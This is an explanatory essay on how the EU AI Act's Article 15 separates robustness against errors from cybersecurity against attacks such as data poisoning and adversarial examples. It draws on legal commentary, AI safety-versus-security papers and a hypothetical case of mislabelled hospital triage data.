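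- **Paragraph 4** requires systems to be "as resilient as possible regarding errors, faults or inconsistencies" in the system or its environment. Providers must take technical and organisational measures, which may include backups. If a system continues to learn in use, they must also limit the risk that its biased outputs will distort its later inputs.
- **Paragraph 5** requires systems to be "resilient" when "unauthorised third parties" exploit weaknesses to change how people use them, what they produce or how well they work. Where appropriate, providers must address poisoned training data, poisoned pre-trained components, adversarial examples, confidentiality attacks and "model flaws".

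Nolte, Rateike and Finck (2025) conclude in *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* that the Act uses "robustness" for protection against unintentional causes and "cybersecurity" for protection against intentional ones. Resistance to adversarial examples, which machine learning researchers call adversarial robustness, therefore belongs to cybersecurity. The altered sign, the backdoor and the extracted medical record fall under paragraph 5, and the foggy sign falls under paragraph 4.

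The Act is less clear about a chatbot that reveals a medical record to someone who was not trying to obtain it. Nobody has attacked the system, so paragraph 5 does not clearly apply, but the disclosure could count as an error under paragraph 4. *From Legal Text to AI-specific Risk Sources* (2026) traces confidentiality attacks to Article 15 but leaks of sensitive information to Article 10, on data governance. The Act therefore treats privacy failures differently depending partly on whether there is an attacker.

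According to Nolte and colleagues, the EU's 2019 ethics guidelines included resistance to attack under "technical robustness and safety". The Commission's 2021 draft of the Act was the first official document in the legislative process to move resistance to attack to cybersecurity. Recital 27, part of the Act's explanatory introduction, still uses the older meaning of robustness.

The split also conflicts with the EU's Cybersecurity Act of 2019, which uses "cybersecurity" in a broader sense because its concept of a cyber threat includes accidents. Yet a certificate under the 2019 law can count as proof of compliance with the AI Act's cybersecurity requirements, to the extent that it covers them.

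### What the wording requires

Nolte and colleagues point out that "as resilient as possible" is stricter than "resilient". They suggest that lawmakers may have expected more from providers on errors because providers have more control over errors than over attackers. The difference is limited because the Act lets providers balance its requirements against one another and leave an acceptable residual risk, but the wording could still matter in a dispute about whether a provider had done enough.

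Paragraph 4 mentions organisational measures, such as staff procedures, while paragraph 5 mentions only technical solutions. The omission is odd because insiders can also be a threat. In the survey by Grosse and colleagues, one respondent described employees who sabotaged the labels on training data. They had permission to edit the labels, so it is unclear whether they would count as "unauthorised third parties", even though paragraph 5 lists data poisoning. *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) reads the duty more broadly, as covering users as well as third parties who deliberately try to bypass a system's safeguards.

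The Act also distinguishes AI-specific vulnerabilities from other weaknesses without defining them. Nolte and colleagues propose a test: if replacing the AI model with rules written by people would remove the vulnerability, it is AI-specific. A stolen administrator's password would remain dangerous, so it is not AI-specific. Membership inference is, because hand-written rules contain no training records to reveal. The test is less clear for altered signs, since a rule-based sign reader might ignore the sticker that fooled the model but misread a different one.

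Other writers do not use the Act's terms consistently. *Regulating AI Agents* uses "robustness" for resistance to deliberate interference, which Nolte and colleagues call cybersecurity. *Assessing High-Risk AI Systems under the EU AI Act* (2025), a framework for checking compliance, groups changing data, broken components and adversarial attacks under "technical robustness and safety". An engineer following that framework could run all the right tests but would still need to sort the results by cause to match them to Article 15.

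### Standards and dates

Technical standards are meant to supply the detail that Article 15 lacks. A system that follows a standard accepted by the Commission is presumed to meet the requirements that standard covers. The Commission originally asked Europe's standards bodies to finish by 30 April 2025. That November, *Lost in Vagueness* (2025) still found that the Act did not define robustness precisely enough and that it was uncertain how detailed the future standards would be.

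The delay contributed to a change in the law. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), an amendment dated 8 July 2026, cites late standards and late national arrangements for checking compliance as reasons the burden on companies was heavier than expected. *The National Law Review* reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) that the amendment postpones the duties for high-risk systems to 2 December 2027 for systems used in listed areas such as employment and education, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. As of December 2026, providers therefore do not yet have to comply with Article 15.

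Some providers may be able to demonstrate compliance with the AI Act's cybersecurity requirements by meeting the general EU cybersecurity rules for digital products, according to a recital quoted in *On the Challenges of Using LLMs in High-Risk AI Recruitment* (2026). They would still have separate duties on accuracy and robustness. A recruitment system could be well protected against intruders and still rank an applicant differently each time it processed the same CV.

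### Should intent decide?

The Act's division by cause resembles one that Lin, Sun and Shroff (2025) propose in *AI Safety vs. AI Security*. They define AI safety as avoiding unintended harmful outcomes and AI security as resilience against intentional attacks. Their safety category includes reliability but is wider, since a system can work consistently and still pursue a badly chosen goal. They argue that confusing the terms leads people to choose the wrong protection.

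Their main example is a message from Alice to Bob. To detect accidental damage, Alice attaches a checksum, a short number calculated from the message. If noise changes the message, the checksum will probably no longer match. But an attacker, Eve, can write a new message and calculate a matching checksum. To stop her, Alice needs an authentication code, which also depends on a secret key that she shares with Bob.

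The example shows why protection against accidents may fail against attackers, and why defenders often don't need to know what caused a change. An authentication code detects both accidental and deliberate changes, so Bob rejects a message whose code does not match without deciding whether noise or Eve changed it.

Lin and colleagues recommend managing both kinds of risk together, because attackers can disable safety mechanisms and exploit accidental flaws. They cite *AI Risk Management Should Incorporate Both Safety and Security* (2024), which also argues for combined management while keeping the two sets of objectives clear. The disagreement is therefore more about when intent should determine how people organise the work than about whether intent matters.

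In their survey *Towards trustworthy agentic AI*, Qi, Li and colleagues (2026) accept Lin and colleagues' definitions but group robustness with safety and privacy with security, because the members of each pair share defences. Their "robustness" covers both natural changes and deliberate attacks. This is useful for engineers who can use the same out-of-range input detector for both. However, a shared defence can help with one problem and worsen the other. Adversarial training, for example, made some image networks perform worse in fog.

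It also matters whose intentions count. Dobbe (2025), in *AI Safety is Stuck in Technical Terms*, objects to saying that foreseeable malfunctions cause "unintended harm". A user may not expect a chatbot to invent a drug dose, but its developer can know that such errors happen. Calling the harm unintended describes the user's state of mind and can obscure the developer's responsibility to prevent it.

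### Reliability and safety

Dobbe also disputes that a reliable model is a safe one. He draws on Nancy Leveson, a pioneer of system safety, the study of how accidents arise from the interaction of machines, people and organisations. Leveson argues that reliability was a good proxy for safety when most accidents came from broken components. In complex software systems, every component can work as specified and the system can still cause an accident.

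High reliability does not guarantee safety. Dobbe gives the example of an accurate face recognition system that people with malicious intent use to marginalise a group. None of the security objectives for the model would prevent this, because the system could keep its training data private, resist altered photographs and do exactly what its owners intended while being used this way. The use would not count as misuse under NIST's taxonomy if the owners had not restricted it.

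Safety also doesn't require high reliability. An airline can fly safely with an AI weather model that is sometimes wrong, as long as the rest of the system prevents a bad forecast from causing an accident. For example, pilots receive live measurements and train for sudden changes.

Part of Dobbe's argument about safety also applies to security, because controls such as those in FIDES can make a system more secure than the language model inside it.

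### A failure with no known cause

A hypothetical hospital case tests these approaches. A model that ranks emergency patients begins to underrate chest pain in patients from one clinic. Engineers trace the problem to 300 training records with the wrong urgency label. Either a data import swapped two codes, or somebody changed the labels on purpose. The access logs from that period no longer exist.

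If intent defines the categories, nobody can say whether this was a safety or a security failure. The hospital can withdraw the model, restore the labels and retrain without knowing, but it needs at least an estimate of how likely sabotage was to decide what to do next. If a faulty import script corrupted the labels, correcting it should prevent a repeat, but a saboteur might look for another way to corrupt the data.

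Suppose that 5 per cent of such faults are deliberate, and that errors confined to one clinic are ten times as likely under sabotage as under an import fault. The odds of sabotage rise from 1 in 19 against to 10 in 19 against:

$$\frac{0.05}{0.95}\times 10 \approx 0.53,$$

which is a probability of about 34 per cent. An accident is still more likely. But if a search that would reliably find a saboteur costs €20,000, and missing one would cost €500,000, the search is worthwhile whenever the probability of sabotage exceeds 4 per cent. The hospital can act sensibly without ever classifying the event.

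This supports managing accidents and attacks together at the start of an investigation, although a hospital could not afford to search for a saboteur after every mislabelled record. Accidents and attacks also need separate estimates afterwards, because past import errors can help predict future ones, but an adversary may change methods once the hospital adds a new check.

NIST's taxonomy defines an integrity violation as deliberate interference, so the event cannot be classified until someone establishes intent. By contrast, Article 15 gives the provider duties concerning both errors and attacks, even when intent is unclear. But a regulator who alleged a breach would have to choose between paragraph 4, which has stricter wording, and paragraph 5. Similar uncertainty could arise in semantic communication, where Zhang and colleagues warn that a deliberate mismatch in shared knowledge can look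 like ordinary drift.

Dobbe's approach starts with the patients. If a nurse examines everyone and can overrule the model, the bad labels may harm nobody, whatever their cause. If the hospital had removed that check because the model was right 99 per cent of the time, this overall accuracy would not have protected the patients with chest pain. Intent still matters even with the nurse's check, because anyone who could change the 300 records may also have read them.
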